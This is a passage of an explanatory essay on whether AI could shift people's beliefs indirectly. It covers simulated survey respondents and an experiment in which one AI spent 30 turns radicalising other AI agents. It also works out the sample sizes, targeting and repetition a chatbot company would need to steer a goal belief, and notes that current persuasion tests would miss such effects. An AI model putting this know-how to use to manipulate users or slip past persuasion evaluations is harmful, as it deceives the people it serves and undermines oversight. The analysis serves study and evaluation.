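Simulated people also have simpler belief systems. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the characteristics of 14,000 respondents to a European survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The simulated answers varied along about five effective dimensions, while real answers varied along nearly ten. The simulated answers correlated with those of the matched respondents at only 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. An ordinary statistical model fitted to the survey reached 0.44 using the same characteristics.

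The models gave answers close to those typical of a given profile, and left out much of what makes individuals differ. Asking a model the same question repeatedly added only 12% of the variation that people's characteristics left unexplained. If Ana and Ben have the same age, country and values but different reasons for opposing a carbon tax, a simulation based on those characteristics will tend to treat them as the same person.

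Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with an American survey of 52 attitudes and found the same simplification. The models' simulated respondents had much higher constraint than real people, and a single dimension explained more of their answers than it did for real people. If two attitudes correlate at 0.2 among people but at 0.4 among simulated respondents, a persuader who treated the simulated correlation as causal would expect twice as much spillover as the human correlation could justify.

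### Spillover inside AI agents

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) changed AI agents' beliefs instead of only measuring how those beliefs correlated. They gave 3,309 agents the characteristics of real American survey respondents. Another AI identified a belief that mattered to each agent and spent 30 turns trying to make that belief more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the agent how important the belief was, how much money and time it would devote to the belief, how it felt about the belief's supporters and opponents, and whether it would accept violence or go to war for it.

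The answers became more extreme for the belief under discussion and for a related belief that the agent had named beforehand. Answers about an unimportant belief, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, stayed comparatively low and stable. Seckin and colleagues interpret this pattern as spillover within a connected belief system.

Many of the belief pairs were close to paraphrases. In one example, the discussed belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the related one was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness, so an argument for the first also supports the second. The agent had also said from the start that it cared little about the unimportant belief, so that belief differed from the related one in more than content. A better comparison would use a belief that the agent considered as important as the related one but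 unrelated to the discussion.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that simulations overstate spillover in people. Coppock and Green found that their op-eds had almost no effect across topics, but they tested whether an argument about transport would change views on taxes. People would probably also change their views of satisfying jobs and meaningful work together. Seckin and colleagues write that AI agents "are not models of humans", and their study concerns the agents' security.

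Simulations may still overstate spillover, because simulated respondents' attitudes are too strongly correlated and simulated listeners can be persuaded too easily. But the spillover ratio could be wrong in either direction. If a simulation exaggerated the change in both beliefs by the same proportion, the ratio would be correct. Researchers could check it by giving simulated readers the same op-eds and 16 questions that Coppock and Green used. New op-eds would be a better test, because a language model may have read about the original results in training.

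### Learning from experiments on many users

A company with many users could skip both the map and the simulation, randomly assign users arguments about different beliefs, and measure the goal belief afterwards. This is the most reliable of the three approaches, but the effects may be so small that detecting them requires an enormous number of people.

Suppose an open conversation moves the treated belief by 0.36 SD, as in the basic income study, and the spillover ratio is 6%, the upper end of the range for Coppock and Green's op-eds. The goal belief then moves by

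0.36 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02 SD.

For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.02 SD needs about 39,200 people per group. Measuring the goal belief beforehand reduces the number by a factor of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With r = 0.8, the requirement falls to 14,100.

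Testing twenty treated beliefs takes twenty treatment groups and a control group. The table compares the 6% ratio with the 20% ratio that seems possible for more closely related beliefs.

| | 6% ratio | 20% ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on goal belief | 0.02 SD | 0.072 SD |
| People per group | 39,200 | 3,025 |
| People per group, with earlier answers | 14,100 | 1,090 |
| Total for 21 groups | 823,000 | 63,500 |
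| Total for 21 groups, with earlier answers | 296,000 | 22,900 |

At a ratio of 20%, even the version without earlier answers would be smaller than the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. At 6%, that version would require 823,000 people, more than ten times as many, but this would be less than 1% of the users of a chatbot with 100 million users.

The experiment could need more people than this. With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if no argument worked. Dividing the threshold by twenty to guard against this raises the total sample at the 6% ratio to about 1.6 million people, or 560,000 using participants' earlier answers. Choosing the best belief is harder than finding one that works. To distinguish an effect of 0.03 SD from one of 0.02 SD, the experiment would need about 157,000 people in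 each of the two groups.

These figures also assume that everyone in a group has the conversation. If only half do, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples, from 823,000 to about 3.3 million. The company has to measure the goal belief too. It might infer the belief from what users write, but inference adds error. When Papakonstantinou and colleagues used a model to rate posts by writers new to it, its ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of the same posts. If inferred beliefs correlated that well with real ones, the sample would have to be a little more than twice as large.

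An imperfect map could make the experiment smaller even if it weren't causally correct. If it narrowed 20 candidate beliefs to five, the experiment would need six groups (about 235,000 people at the 6% ratio) instead of 21. The map would only have to include a good candidate more often than chance, and the experiment would correct its mistakes. The three approaches may therefore be more useful together than their individual weaknesses suggest.

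### What such an experiment would teach a persuader

The experiment would measure each argument's total effect on the goal belief, combining all the ways the argument changes it. If people who hear that automation will destroy office jobs become more favourable to basic income, they may have changed their minds because they now expect unemployment, or because the conversation made them sympathise with people who lose their jobs. The total effect is enough for steering, because a persuader can use an argument that works without knowing why it works.

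However, the total doesn't show what a different argument about the same belief would do. Messages rarely change one belief alone, so the result depends on the message as much as on the belief it addresses. If sympathy caused the change, a dry forecast of job losses might convince people just as well about automation without changing their views on basic income.

The result is also an average. An average effect of 0.02 SD could mean that everyone moves by 0.02 SD. It could also mean that 60% of people move by 0.10 SD towards the goal and 40% move by 0.10 SD away from it:

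0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD.

In the second case, a persuader who could tell the groups apart would gain five times as much per person by talking only to the first group. But finding the groups takes more data, because measuring an effect of 0.02 SD separately in ten kinds of people would require the full sample for each kind. Personal maps might help in choosing which differences between people to examine, but current models predict individual change poorly, which is a reason to expect limited gains.

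### How much could indirect persuasion achieve?

One way to judge these effects is to estimate how many people would switch sides on an issue. The table assumes a million people whose views follow a bell curve, with half on each side, and who each have one conversation.

| Conversation | Average change in goal belief | Net number who switch sides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct argument | 0.36 SD | 141,000 |
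| Indirect argument, 20% ratio | 0.072 SD | 29,000 |
| Indirect argument, 6% ratio | 0.02 SD | 8,000 |

More persuasive AI doesn't narrow the gap between direct and indirect argument if it improves both equally. Better maps could narrow it, but only by finding stronger links that already exist. If the strongest available link had a ratio of 0.4, indirect persuasion using a perfect map would produce a change of 0.14 SD, still well below the change from the direct conversation.

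The links between beliefs may also change before anyone can use them. In Brandt's farm subsidy experiment, they changed when people learned a party's position. An election or a recession could also change the links in a map that took a million people to test. If a rival persuader reaches the same listeners with an equally effective argument for the opposite conclusion, the two effects cancel in a simple linear model. A rival could also argue about the goal belief directly, and one such conversation could outweigh several indirect ones.

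One reason for concern is that a net change of 8,000 people per million could decide a close vote, even if no single conversation had a noticeable effect. But that would require reaching a large share of voters. If only one person in a hundred had the conversation, the net change would be 80 per million at the 6% ratio and 290 at 20%.

Repetition could partly make up for small effects. Ten conversations about ten different beliefs, each moving the goal by 0.02 SD, would move it by 0.2 SD if the effects added up and lasted. But in the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of AI's immediate effect on policy opinions remained after a month, a loss of about 60%. If the loss continued at that rate, the effect of one conversation a month would level off where each month's gain equals the loss:

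0.02 / 0.6 = 0.03 SD at a 6% ratio
0.072 / 0.6 = 0.12 SD at a 20% ratio.

Even the second figure is only a third of the immediate effect of one open, direct conversation. It also assumes that the listener keeps talking and that every new argument works as well as the first. In the eight-week study of hidden persuasion, people who heard more arguments didn't change their minds more, so the real limit may be lower. It could also be higher, because the effect seems to fade more slowly over time. In their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, more than would remain if it shrank by 60% every month.

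A chatbot can also adapt by tracking the reasons someone gives, dropping arguments that aren't working, and returning to the subject weeks later. Moore and colleagues found that about half the people in one group barely changed their minds during a conversation, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. An AI that could identify the people who shift would waste less effort on those who don't. The researchers acknowledge that realistic simulated listeners could be used to optimise manipulation as well as to study it, and they recommend safeguards such as human oversight and tests for deception.

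Current tests of AI persuasion would probably miss indirect effects. As Moore and colleagues point out, most studies measure belief in one proposition before and after the conversation. A model that changed other beliefs would get the same score as one that didn't. Asking about untreated beliefs would make the questionnaire longer but wouldn't require a new kind of experiment. With one treated belief and a control group, detecting spillover at the 20% ratio would take about 6,000 people, or 2,200 if the analysis also used their earlier answers. At 6%, it would take about 78,000 people, or 28,000 with earlier answers.
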